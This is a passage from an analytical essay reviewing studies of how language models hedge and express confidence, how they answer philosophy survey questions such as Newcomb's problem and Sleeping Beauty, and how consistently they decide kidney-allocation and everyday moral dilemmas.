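where *v* is the confidence. This equals 0.5 when *d* is 1, but 0.75 when *d* is 0.5. So a model that attached the same middling hedge to everything it said would score 0.75, even though its hedges told the user nothing.

### How much prompting helps

Without instructions about uncertainty, the 16 models had average scores of 0.36 to 0.54 over ten sets of questions. They often expressed no uncertainty, even when their answers varied widely between runs. Asking them to express uncertainty raised their scores, and the exact wording of the request mattered little. With the best simple prompt for each set of questions, the averages ranged from 0.50 to 0.62.

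Ordinary calibration methods, which aim to match a model's confidence to its accuracy, were a poor substitute. Of the three that Liu and colleagues tried, one made little consistent difference and the other two reduced the scores to between 0.10 and 0.29.

Their own remedy is a "metacognitive" prompt, which tells the model that it is good at sensing its own uncertainty and gives it examples of hedging phrases. Liu and colleagues also tested a version with the hedging phrases but no mention of sensing uncertainty. The table shows the scores on PopQA, a set of factual questions. Where there are two figures, the prompts came from two different models:

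| Model | Simple request | Hedging phrases only | Full metacognitive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

People preferred answers from the metacognitive prompt to those from the simple request 83% of the time. Even so, the best scores in the table only equal the 0.75 that a model could get by hedging everything equally. The hedging phrases alone also produced at least half of each gain. The models may therefore have learned mainly to hedge more often, and only partly to hedge in the right places.

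In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) found some support for this suspicion. They allowed for the possibility that a model uses "perhaps" differently from people but consistently. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. For each hedging phrase, they averaged the model's sampled confidence over all the sentences containing it.

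These averages were close together. Their standard deviation, as a fraction of their mean, was 0.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.16 for GPT-5 and at most 0.29 for any model. If Gemini's phrases had a mean confidence of 0.80, for example, a typical phrase would differ from that mean by about 0.06. A model that nearly always repeats its answers would also show a small spread. Liu and Cohan reply that confidence on most tasks ranged from 0 to 1, but a few unstable answers would produce that range.

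The presence of a hedge carried some information about a model's confidence, but the choice of hedge, such as "possibly" or "it is likely", carried much less. When Liu and Cohan ranked a model's phrases by confidence, counting "no hedge" as a phrase, the order was usually similar from one set of questions to another. For Qwen3-32B, the average rank correlation between sets was 0.88, but it fell to 0.27 without the unhedged sentences.

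Liu and Cohan also tried a metacognitive prompt on four of the models, and it made the phrases even harder to tell apart. The spread fell from 0.22 to 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B. Even their ordinary prompt invited the models to hedge when uncertain, so the study doesn't show how models use these phrases unprompted.

Neither study was about contested questions. Both also scored the models' accuracy, which requires accepted answers, and most of the questions in the earlier study were about facts, science or mathematics. The most likely exception is SelfAware, a question set that tests whether models recognise questions they can't answer. Without special prompting, the models scored between 0.40 and 0.61 on it, about the same as on difficult factual questions.

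Models probably also have trouble matching their hedges to unstable answers in philosophy, since nothing in the method depends on the subject. They may not speak as flatly there, though, because they may have learned to be more careful about ethics and politics than about trivia. Liu and colleagues also left out replies that gave no answer. These made up at most 5% of the total in any of their tests but could be far more common on contested questions.

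### Hedging that hides a fixed view

A model's wording can also be less decisive than its answers. Suppose a user asks two models whether people have free will. One replies, "People have free will, and determinism is no threat to it." The other replies, "This is a complex issue on which thoughtful people disagree. Still, it seems that people have free will and that determinism is no threat to it." The user asks each model 20 more times, and both give the same verdict every time. Someone who saw only one reply from the second model might wrongly think that it was nearly undecided and could easily have given the opposite verdict.

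If a judge rated the decisiveness of the two verdicts at 1.0 and 0.4, their faithful calibration scores would also be 1.0 and 0.4, because the confidence in both is 1.0. The first model would get a perfect score for flatly stating a view that about four in ten of the philosophers in the 2020 survey didn't share. Faithful calibration tests, at best, whether a model's words match its confidence, so a dogmatic model can still score well.

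The second model's low score doesn't prove that it hedged without real doubt, either. It might have a credence of 0.6 and always give the answer it considers more likely. In that case, "it seems" is accurate, and the first model's unhedged wording would be the wrong example to follow. The opening sentence may also describe the real disagreement among philosophers rather than the model's own doubt.

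Researchers could test whether a phrase is merely a habit by checking when the model uses it. If the second model says "a complex issue" both when asked whether slavery was wrong and when asked questions on which its verdict changes from run to run, users can't judge its confidence from the phrase. Researchers could also give the model strong arguments against its view of free will. If none changed its verdict or how strongly it hedged, its apparent openness would be hard to take seriously.

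### Searching for contested claims without hedges

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for topics on which a model states contested claims as settled fact. A Gemini model proposes a topic, writes 20 questions about it and sends them to GPT-4o mini, a fairly old OpenAI model. A program then checks each answer for words on a list of hedges. The search covers fields such as nutrition, history and economics. Its sample questions include whether seed oils cause inflammation and what mainly caused the collapse of Bronze Age civilisations.

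A search that tries enough topics will find some false patterns by luck. To guard against this, Madras and colleagues treat each topic as a series of bets that the model leaves out hedges unusually often there. The stake starts at $1, and each batch of questions multiplies it by

$$\kappa\,p^{\kappa-1}$$

where *p* is the probability of a result at least that extreme if the topic is nothing unusual, and κ is a number between 0 and 1 fixed in advance. If κ is 0.5, a batch with *p* = 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, while one with *p* = 0.64 reduces it to 0.625 of its previous value. The method reports only the topics with large enough winnings, and sets the threshold so that on average no more than 10% of the reported patterns should be false.

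The search produced about 12 patterns per run, and nearly all of them held up when the researchers tested them on new questions. When the researchers instead asked GPT-4o mini to describe when it hedges, it made 7.5 claims per run on average, of which fewer than one held up.

The statistics are careful, but the meaning of the patterns depends on the baseline. A topic counts as a case of overconfidence if GPT-4o mini gives an unhedged answer more than 33% of the time. The justification in the search instructions is that a well-calibrated model should hedge on contested topics at least 67% of the time, with no measurement cited. With 100 questions and the usual 5% threshold, about 42 unhedged answers would be enough to confirm a pattern, so the model could hedge in the other 58 and still count as overconfident.

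The right rate of hedging varies between contested topics. If the evidence strongly favours one answer about seed oils, a model can reasonably leave out the hedge every time, even though the subject is controversial. But any unhedged answer about the Bronze Age collapse is too confident if historians are evenly split over it.

Longer answers are also more likely to be counted as hedged, because the program counts an answer as hedged if it contains even one hedge word. Suppose each sentence has a 10% chance of containing a hedge word, whatever the topic. Then 73% of three-sentence answers will contain no hedge, compared with 12% of 20-sentence answers. Some of the patterns might therefore be topics on which GPT-4o mini gives short answers. Madras and colleagues could check this by comparing answers of equal length.

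Hedge words are also an unreliable sign of uncertainty. In "Drought destroyed these civilisations, and it may have lasted for decades", the hedge applies only to how long the drought lasted. "Specialists are split between drought and invasion, and the evidence doesn't decide between them" expresses much more doubt about the cause without using "may", "perhaps" or "possibly". A judge that rates each claim separately, as in Liu and colleagues' work, can avoid some of these mistakes, but its ratings had a correlation of only about 0.67 with people's ratings of how decisive a text sounded.

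## How confident are models about the standard questions of philosophy?

Philosophers split on most of the questions in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey. In 2026, David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University's London campus, gave the survey to a variety of leading language models. According to Northeastern's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, he found that the models often agreed with one another even where philosophers disagree. This surprised him because companies market some models, such as Claude and Grok, as having quite different outlooks.

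The answers of Freeborn's models also differed from the philosophers' on some questions. For example, they favoured vegetarianism or veganism, while the most popular answer among philosophers was that eating meat is permissible. He thinks the models' answers resemble the views of Bayesian rationalists, who treat belief as a matter of probability, and of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. He is cautious about calling these answers beliefs, because they may reflect a role suggested by the prompt and may change under pressure. But they show which views a user is likely to meet in an ordinary conversation.

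Older models also agreed on several questions. *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, an informal comparison from January 2025, put questions from the survey to DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Grok-2, asking how each would answer "if you had opinions on them". All five answered that free will is compatible with determinism, that there are moral facts and that the mind is physical. All but Gemini chose only box B in Newcomb's problem. They differed on some other questions, such as whether a traveller would survive a teletransporter that destroys them and builds a replica. GPT-4o answered that the traveller would die, while Claude, Gemini and Grok answered that the traveller would survive.

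Five philosophers picked at random would rarely agree this much. About 59% of those who answered the survey think free will is compatible with determinism, so the chance that all five would say so is 0.59⁵, or 7%. The chance that all five would say there are moral facts is 9%, and the chance that all five would say the mind is physical is 4%.

Models can agree in this way without being overconfident. If each had a credence of only 0.6 in the same answer, they would all pick it, so a survey answer shows which view a model favors but not how confident it is.

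Repeating the survey gives a little more information. *LLMs views on philosophy 2026* (2026) describes a test in which each model took it five times at its default settings. Claude Opus 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2 took only box B in every run, and every model always accepted that some knowledge doesn't depend on experience. The table shows three of the larger gaps between the pooled model answers and the philosophers:

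| View | Models | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| There is a "hard problem" of explaining why brain processes come with experience | 90% | 62% |
| We should revise our racial categories | 83% | 32% |
| Questions about what exists have answers, but not deep ones | 83% | 28% |

A model that gives the same answer in five runs might still answer differently in others. If a model took only box B 80% of the time, it would have about a one-in-three chance of doing so in all five runs. At the usual 5% threshold, five matching answers rule out only the possibility that the model gives that answer less than about 55% of the time.

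The models in this test also leaned towards the view that there is little philosophical knowledge, whereas philosophers lean towards the view that there is a lot. Someone who thinks philosophers know little should have modest credences on most philosophical questions. The models may have had modest credences and still picked the same side each time, but a user who saw only their picks couldn't tell how confident the models were.

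Models also disagree on some questions. A reader of the results recalled a conversation in which GPT-5 argued that moral facts exist and Claude Opus 4.1 denied it, until GPT-5 persuaded Claude to concede. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that at least one model's view of the foundations of ethics was easy to change.

### One box and one third

In an informal test in early 2026, a blogger asked seven models for their "personal answers" to Newcomb's problem and the Sleeping Beauty problem, with a percentage confidence in each answer. Four of the models were from American companies (ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4) and three were from Chinese companies (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max).

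In the Sleeping Beauty problem, Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, knowing that experimenters will toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she can't tell which day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

"Halfers" answer one half, because the coin is fair and Beauty knew all along that she would wake at least once. "Thirders" answer one third, because over 100 runs of the experiment she could expect to wake 50 times after heads and 100 times after tails, so a third of her awakenings would follow heads.

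All seven models took only box B in Newcomb's problem and answered one third in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Their agreement on box B is hard to explain as deference to philosophers, because more philosophers take both boxes. Among surveyed philosophers who chose a side, 44% took only box B, so seven picked at random from that group would all do so only 0.3% of the time.

The percentages were much less stable than the verdicts. The blogger had got notably different figures on other occasions with slightly different prompts. ChatGPT was more confident about Newcomb's problem than about Sleeping Beauty in two replies, but less confident in another. Claude sometimes gave up its answer of one third to Sleeping Beauty after the blogger took it through a series of posts arguing against that answer. It then favoured a version of the halfer view, with 55% confidence.

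The blogger noticed that models tended to be more confident about Sleeping Beauty than about Newcomb's problem, and guessed that the reverse is true of people. The figures varied so much that this ordering may not mean much. The blogger also asked each question only a few times. Saved preferences in the blogger's personal Claude and ChatGPT accounts could have affected the replies, though anonymous checks gave roughly the same results. The word "personal" could also have affected the replies, and Qwen refused to give a personal answer when the blogger asked it again.

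Even without an answer key, we can test whether a model's stated confidence is stable, and it fails if small changes of wording change it. A single modest figure is therefore weak evidence that a model has a modest credence, because the next prompt may produce a different one. For example, DeepSeek stated 70% confidence in taking only box B in Newcomb's problem, which seems suitably modest for a question that divides experts, but that figure alone is weak evidence of DeepSeek's credence.

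### A box with $1,001 in it

The blogger then asked whether the models would change their answer if box B could hold at most $1,001 instead of $1 million. The idea came from the essayist Brian Tomasik, who had pointed out that the usual version gives anyone unsure how to reason a strong incentive to take only box B.

On evidential decision theory, a person's choice counts as evidence of what the predictor did. Let *M* be the sum that the predictor may put in box B, and *p* the probability that the prediction is right. The expected values are

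$$V(\text{B alone}) = pM \qquad V(\text{both}) = 1000 + (1-p)M$$

so taking B alone is better only if

$$p > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{500}{M}$$

If B might hold a million dollars, evidential reasoning favours taking B alone as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. If B might hold only $1,001, the predictor has to be right more than 99.95% of the time. At 99% accuracy, B alone is then worth 0.99 × $1,001, or about $991, and both boxes are worth $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001, or about $1,010, so evidential reasoning favours taking both.

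Only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes. Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini still took only box B, though Gemini became much less confident. DeepSeek did the calculation for an accuracy of 99% and went from 70% confidence in taking only box B to 95% confidence in taking both.

The question didn't say how accurate the predictor was, so a model could have a good reason to keep its answer. If the predictor is never wrong, taking only box B yields $1,001 and taking both boxes yields $1,000. Claude made this comparison when it explained why its answer hadn't changed. It added that the size of the original prize had been part of the appeal of taking only box B.

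Grok's answer is harder to defend. It calculated an expected payoff of about $990 for B alone and $1,010 for both boxes, and still took B alone. The blogger suggested that Grok was acting more on principle than DeepSeek was, but it is hard to find a principle that supports this choice. Causal decision theory, which is based only on what a choice brings about, always favours both boxes, and evidential decision theory favours both at these odds. Functional decision theory recommends whichever output of a person's decision procedure would have the best results, given that the predictor has modelled that procedure. If the predictor's model is right 99% of the time, the expected payoffs are the same and this theory also favours both boxes. Grok may simply have learned that B alone is the answer to Newcomb's problem.

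DeepSeek's switch doesn't prove that it reasons evidentially, either. Consider someone who isn't sure whether to follow the evidential or the causal theory. In the usual version with 99% accuracy, the evidential theory values B alone at $990,000 and both boxes at $11,000, a difference of $979,000. The causal theory puts both boxes ahead by $1,000. If this person weighs each difference by their credence *c* in the evidential theory, they should take B alone whenever

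$$979{,}000\,c > 1{,}000\,(1-c)$$

which holds for any *c* above about 0.1%. When box B holds at most $1,001 and the predictor is 99% accurate, both theories favour taking both boxes, so the same person should switch.

Philosophers dispute whether we can weigh theories against one another in this way. But the calculation shows that "95% confident in taking box B alone" could mean two things. The model may have a credence of 0.95 that one-boxers are right about rational choice, or it may think they are probably wrong but take box B alone because that risks a small sum for a chance at a large prize. A researcher comparing the model's confidence with philosophers' opinions would have to ask about the theory and the choice separately.

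The blogger also asked whether someone who enjoys smoking should smoke if smoking is harmless but a gene causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. A simple evidential reasoner would abstain, since smoking is a sign of having the gene. All six models that answered chose to smoke, and only Kimi had low confidence. Functional decision theory recommends both smoking and taking only box B, and some of the models mentioned that theory. But a model that had learned a popular answer to each puzzle separately would make the same choices, and it could cite the theory without having used it.

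### Models playing philosophers

Models also understate disagreement when they imitate particular people. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, collected the online profiles of 277 professional philosophers, including their survey answers. They gave seven models each philosopher's workplace, doctorate, specialities and interests, but not the survey answers, and told the models to answer the 100 survey questions as that philosopher.

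They scored each answer from 0 for "reject" to 1 for "accept", with 0.25 and 0.75 for leaning one way and 0.5 for agnosticism. For each question they calculated the variance, the average squared distance of the answers from their mean. The real philosophers had an average variance 1.4 to 2.4 times as high as the models did. The table leaves out the seventh model, a version of Llama with extra training:

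| Source of answers | Average variance per question | Missing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Real philosophers | 0.062 | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.043 | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 37% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.029 | 30% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.028 | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 52% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.026 | 51% |

On ten questions, Claude's simulated philosophers showed no disagreement at all. Llama's showed none on seven, including Sleeping Beauty.

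When the models did give philosophers different views, they often relied on stereotypes. In GPT-5.1's answers, specializing in the philosophy of biology had a correlation of 0.93 with the view that a person's identity over time is biological. The strongest correlation between any speciality and any view in the full 2020 survey was 0.29. Specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to hold an Aristotelian view of practical reason in that survey, but the models put the gap at 69 points on average. GPT-5.1 did correctly predict that philosophers of religion would be much more likely than others to believe in God.

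These results measure how well a model predicts other people's views, not its own credence. A model could hold a reasonable credence of 0.6 that the mind is physical and still be bad at guessing what individual philosophers think. But if a model should take expert disagreement into account, as conciliationists hold, then a model that underestimates the disagreement will tend to be too confident.

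The experiment may also exaggerate how far the models underestimate disagreement among philosophers. Shi and Haupt ran the models at a temperature of 0, at which a model always produces its most probable token. Suppose a model gives each of the 277 philosophers a 60% probability of accepting that the mind is physical and a 40% probability of rejecting it. At a temperature of 1, about 166 of the simulated philosophers would accept the view and 111 would reject it, for a variance of 0.24. At a temperature of 0, all 277 would accept it and the variance would be zero, although the probabilities would be the same. Shi and Haupt leave the effect of temperature to future work.

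The human figures are also incomplete, with 81% of the answers missing and about 53 left per question, all from people who chose to answer. Shi and Haupt argue that philosophers skip questions they haven't thought hard about, whichever side they would take. Even if that is right, those philosophers would probably have given milder answers, and including them would have lowered the human variance.

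Low variance can also come from mild answers. If half of a group accepts a view and half rejects it, the variance is 0.25. If each half only leans toward its side, the variance falls to 0.0625, although the group is just as evenly divided. More than half of Qwen's answers were "lean toward", and more than half of Mistral's were "agnostic". Such mild answers might count in the models' favour in a study of overconfidence.

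The program discarded about 6% of Llama's responses as invalid because they didn't match any permitted option. Shi and Haupt found that two-thirds of these were hedges, such as "combination of views", so the analysis left out some hedged answers. Given these limits, the stereotyping is the more convincing result, because a temperature of 0 can't by itself explain why all seven models attributed an Aristotelian view to ancient philosophers so much more often than real ones hold it.

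### Why do models agree?

Models from different companies may agree because they are trained on largely the same text. People who write about Newcomb's problem online may favour taking only box B more than philosophers do, especially on forums where Bayesian rationalists gather. This would explain why models answer the problem differently from philosophers, and it fits Freeborn's observation about which groups the models resemble.

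Models converge even where no answer is better than another. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared 105 models from more than 20 labs on questions with many equally good answers. When the models had to name a tree, 95% of all answers were "oak". Models that avoided the most popular answer mostly chose the same alternative. For example, 91% of the condiments named other than ketchup were "mustard". *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) also found that models respond similarly to open-ended requests. The models' agreement on box B could likewise arise without B being the better answer.

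Shared text can't be the whole explanation, because it contains plenty of disagreement. *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* reports that newer models give more varied information than older ones but still less than a web search does. Something in how companies build or use models must turn a mixture of views into a nearly uniform answer.

Preference training is a likely cause. After a model has learned from text, companies usually train it further on judgements, often from human raters, about which of two responses is better. *Generative AI mode collapse* describes a severe loss of variety as a side effect of this training. Raters could also favour particular views. The blogger who ran the Newcomb test suggested that taking only box B may sound more cooperative or thoughtful than taking both.

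Preference training can apparently reduce the variety of a model's answers even when raters favour no single view. Shi and Haupt gave Llama 3.1 8B preference training in which the better response was always a real philosopher's answer and the worse one was its opposite. The training examples came from 226 philosophers who disagreed with one another. Even so, the variance of Llama's answers fell from 0.042 to 0.028, and on 15 questions it gave every simulated philosopher the same answer. The relationships between its answers to different questions did become more like those in the real philosophers' answers. The experiment used one small model and only 3,434 training examples.

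How confident a model sounds also depends on how the question is asked. *The AIs seem like EAs* (2026) describes a May 2026 test that put moral questions to ten configurations of seven models. When asked which jobs are morally best, the models usually hedged and gave no concrete advice. When the tester added "People disagree, but pick an answer using your best judgment," they gave definite answers, mostly the kind of advice that effective altruists give.

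A forced choice can therefore make a model sound much surer than it did a moment before. It also turns a slight leaning shared by several models into unanimous answers. But it doesn't by itself explain why different models choose the same answer, since models with no particular leaning would give different answers when forced to choose.

Recent models still agree on many questions about values, but not on all of them. *What Futures Do AI Models Want?* (Gundlach, 2026) found "surprisingly similar preferences" about the long-term future in an exploratory test that cost less than $20. For example, the models agreed substantially on which causes deserve priority, and they were relatively comfortable with futures in which digital minds replace biological humans. They disagreed more sharply about human authority over AI, where Anthropic's models stood out, and about how to enforce a pause in AI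 development. Perhaps companies train their models more deliberately on those two subjects, and the models agree on others partly because nobody has tried to shape their views there.

The models may also agree because they have found the better answer. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) points out that training is supposed to make models more accurate, which by itself narrows the range of what they produce. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues reported in December 2024 that models with better general abilities, and those that did better on questions about decision theory, were more likely to take only box B. We would expect this if taking only box B were right and better reasoners tended to see it. But more capable models may have learned the popular answer more thoroughly, so the correlation doesn't favour either explanation by much.

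B alone might also be a better answer for a model than for a person. Someone with a copy of a model could run it in advance and see what it chooses, which makes an accurate predictor more plausible. This may influence a model that interprets "what is your personal answer?" as a question about its own situation. But as the blogger replied, most models run with some randomness in their output, and people answering the problem are already supposed to assume an accurate predictor.

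The models' agreement on box B should change our own credence only slightly if their shared training makes them almost as likely to agree on B when it is wrong. For example, if they would all choose B with probability 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong, someone who started at even odds should multiply those odds by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, which raises their credence in B from 0.5 to only 0.53. These probabilities are guesses, but the result of the tree question suggests that the second one shouldn't be low.

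### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers could compare a model's answers before and after preference training. Astral Codex Ten's *How Do AIs' Political Opinions Change As They Get Smarter And Better-Trained?* discusses a paper that made this comparison for political and other opinions, in some cases tracking them step by step through training. If a model already gave most of its probability to box B before preference training, the text it learned from would be the more likely source of that preference. If the preference appeared later, researchers could study the raters, for instance by asking them to compare equally well-written arguments for each choice. They would also need to vary the hidden instructions that companies add to users' prompts, which Freeborn names as another possible influence.

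Researchers could measure how much the forced choice contributes to the models' agreement by asking for a credence in every answer, including the answer that no fact settles the matter. Seven models that all choose box B might have credences in it close to 0.5, or they might have credences of 0.95, in which case their agreement wouldn't depend on the format.

Changing the numbers in Newcomb's problem would show whether a model is reasoning or repeating a familiar answer. With the usual $1,000 in box A and $1,001 in box B, an evidential reasoner should take both boxes if the predictor is right 99.9% of the time, but only box B if it is right 99.99% of the time. A model that gives the same answer at both levels isn't following that theory, whatever reasons it states. Researchers could also disguise the problem, for example as a story about a landlord and a deposit, so that the model can't recognise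 it by name.

None of these tests would show directly that taking only box B is the right choice. If models agree on that choice because of a reason that decision theorists who take both boxes have missed, the models should be able to explain the reason to them, and some of those theorists should change their minds.

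## Do models hesitate over hard moral choices as people do?

Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it. The first supports a dependant but would live for only 10 more years, and the second has no dependants but would live for 20. Someone who understands the case may still be unable to choose, because there is a strong reason on each side. Their hesitation can accurately reflect that neither reason clearly outweighs the other, or even that no fact settles which choice is right. If a model picks a patient without hesitating, either it has found a reason that people miss or its answer leaves out the conflict between these reasons.

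People's final choices often don't show how much they hesitated, so anyone who saw only the choices would think them surer than they were. In an interview for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), one participant faced a choice much like this one, called it really difficult and, "in a spot of indecisiveness", decided by the years of life gained. Eight participants decided hard cases by a single prominent feature, while some others gave each patient points.

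### What people mean by flipping a coin

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) recruited Americans online and showed them 15 pairs of kidney patients who differed in age, drinking and number of child dependants. One group of 62 people could show hesitation by flipping a coin instead of choosing a patient, while another group of 60 had to choose. The first group flipped the coin in 275 of 930 answers (30%), and the share ranged from 11% to 56% across pairs.

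Many of the people who flipped the coin probably leaned towards one patient. Among those who had to choose, 83% of votes went to the more popular patient in each pair. If the coin-flippers had no leanings, splitting their votes evenly should give about the same result, but it gives only 77%. To reach 83%, about 71% of the coin flips would have to count as votes for the more popular patient. When the only difference was that one patient had three drinks a week and the other four, people who had to choose overwhelmingly favoured the lighter drinker. Most people who could flip a coin did, apparently because they didn't think one drink a week was a good enough reason to decide who lives.

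It is less clear that conflicting reasons explain most of the hesitation. In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues fitted several formulas to the choices of 106 people who used the coin at least once. For 29 of them, the best fit was a formula in which people hesitate when the patients seem nearly equal, and for 22 it was one in which people hesitate when both patients seem deserving. The formula for conflict, in which people hesitate unless one patient is better in every respect by some margin, was the best fit for nobody. But that formula represents conflict crudely, because it depends only on the respect in which a patient compares worst, not on how large the advantages are in other respects.

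People may also flip a coin to avoid responsibility for the outcome, so we can't infer much from a flip about how strong the reasons are. In the second study, 26 other participants never used the coin in 40 comparisons. So a model doesn't have to hesitate 30% of the time to be reasonable, but if it almost never hesitates, we should ask why.

### Giving models the same option

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) put 14 of these pairs to eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-R1, and later added Gemini 2.5 Pro. The patients differed in one respect in nine pairs and in several respects in the other five. Each model went through the whole set 60 times.

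When the models had to choose a patient, they rarely departed from their own most common answer. Llama 3.3 did so in only 0.2% of its choices, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in 6.3%, the highest share for any of the original eight models. Among people, 17% of choices went against the majority. The comparison isn't quite fair, because it compares disagreement among many people with repeated runs of one model, and a single person who answered the same question 60 times would probably give much the same answer each time.

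Offering a coin flip is a better test of hesitation, since one person can choose it in a single answer. When Dickerson and colleagues added "Flip a coin" to the permitted answers, the models still chose a patient in nearly every case. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the coin flip more often than the other models, but much less often than people did.

The researchers then replaced the coin with four other ways of not choosing: "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". The models rarely chose any of these, although the wording affected how often Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash declined to pick a patient. The options differ in meaning, so a model with no clear preference between two patients could still reject the claim that neither deserves the kidney.

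The models may have shown no hesitation partly because a single feature often decided their choice. In another experiment, they compared patients who were young or old, rare or frequent drinkers, and either healthy or in remission from skin cancer. The two DeepSeek models nearly always chose the younger patient, regardless of drinking or health. People also gave age the most weight, but they might still choose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer. If a model in effect ranks the reasons in a fixed order, as the models did in the earlier test of bundles, there is no conflict between the reasons for it to report.

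Models that gave firm answers didn't always have stable preferences. When the researchers described patient B before patient A, Claude 3.5 Haiku's preferred patient changed in 36% of the pairs. When they shuffled the order of the questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash's preference changed in 43%. Almost all of these changes were in pairs where the patients had different numbers of dependants. A person whose choice depended on which patient came first would have good reason to say "I can't decide". Gemini 2.5 Pro, the newest model in the study, kept the same preferences under every reordering.

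### Training models to hesitate

Dickerson and colleagues also tried to train four open-weight models to hesitate, using 3,960 decisions by 132 people who had the coin as an option. They tested the models on other decisions by the same people. None of the models used the coin before training, but they used it often afterwards. The best of them, Qwen 3 14B, matched 66% of the human decisions, up from 45%.

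The trained models mostly did not flip the coin in the same cases as people did. More than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they did not flip it in more than 75% of the cases where the person had. This may be little better than chance. If people flipped the coin 30% of the time, as in the first 2020 study, then 70% of the flips by a model that flipped at random would come in cases where the person had chosen a patient.

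The task may have been partly impossible, however, because the prompt didn't specify whose decision the model had to match. Two people can see the same pair of patients and reasonably differ on whether to use the coin. A small neural network fitted to each person separately predicted 76% of that person's decisions, compared with 67% for a network fitted to everyone at once. A fairer test would check whether a model hesitates most over the pairs where the largest share of people hesitate.

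### How much do a model's moral choices vary?

A model that never picks the coin might still choose different patients in different runs. Nino Scherrer and colleagues introduced a measure of this in 2023, called marginal action entropy, to see how far a model's moral choices vary across runs and phrasings. If *p* is the share of answers that choose action *k*, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

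If a model gives the same answer in all six runs, the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. If it chooses one action in three runs and the other in three, the entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5) ≈ 0.69, the maximum for two actions. With a third category for refusals, the maximum is ln 3, or about 1.10.

The models that Scherrer and colleagues tested are now long out of date. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, measured the entropy of four newer ones, with six runs per question. The last column shows the split of answers that produces each model's highest value:

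| Model | Mean entropy | Highest entropy | Split in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.011 | 0.64 | 4–2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.012 | 0.64 | 4–2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.012 | 0.45 | 5–1 |
| o3 | 0.021 | 1.01 | 3–2–1 |

These averages are very low. GPT-4o's average is what we would get if one of its answers differed from the rest on each of four questions and all its answers agreed on 141 others.

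Carro and colleagues began with 300 questions and dropped the 155 on which at least one of the four models changed its stance when the question was reworded. The averages cover only the remaining 145, so the models may look consistent partly because the researchers had removed the questions on which they weren't. If each model had been equally likely to change its stance, independently of the others, each would have done so on about 17% of the 300 questions. If they tended to change on the same questions, the rate for each would have been higher.

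The prompt also told the models not to adopt a neutral stance, so low entropy can't show that they had no doubts. Some of the questions were easy, such as whether a personal trainer should claim false qualifications, and a model should answer those the same way every time.

### Which changes flip a verdict?

In a larger study, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) varied both the stories and the instructions. They took 2,939 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B whether the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one was at fault. The models could also answer that a case needed more information. Another model then rewrote each story while keeping the conflict the same. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten stories and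 agreed that all of them preserved the conflict.

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| A trivial detail added, altered or removed | 7.5% |
| A remark added to sway the verdict | 10.8% |
| The story retold from a different viewpoint | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after it | 22.8% |
| Same instructions, moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No instructions, only the story | 55.0% |

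Three runs on the same unedited story did not all give the same verdict for 8.3% of the stories. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva therefore treat the effect of trivial edits as noise. But when three runs split two to one, only one of them differs from the majority, so noise alone would change about 3% of single verdicts. The trivial edits probably had a small effect beyond that noise.

The remarks meant to sway the verdict sometimes had the opposite effect. In one story, a man questions his girlfriend's request for Earl Grey tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models found no one at fault. When the story ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question about his behaviour, three of the four blamed him. That remark could be relevant as evidence of how he treats her.

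The change of viewpoint is a better test but still imperfect, because the retold stories also dropped the forum's slang and came with different instructions to match. A model may predict what the forum's members would say when it recognises the forum, but give its own judgement when those clues are missing. The way a narrator tells a story can also be evidence about the narrator, and a neutral retelling removes that evidence.

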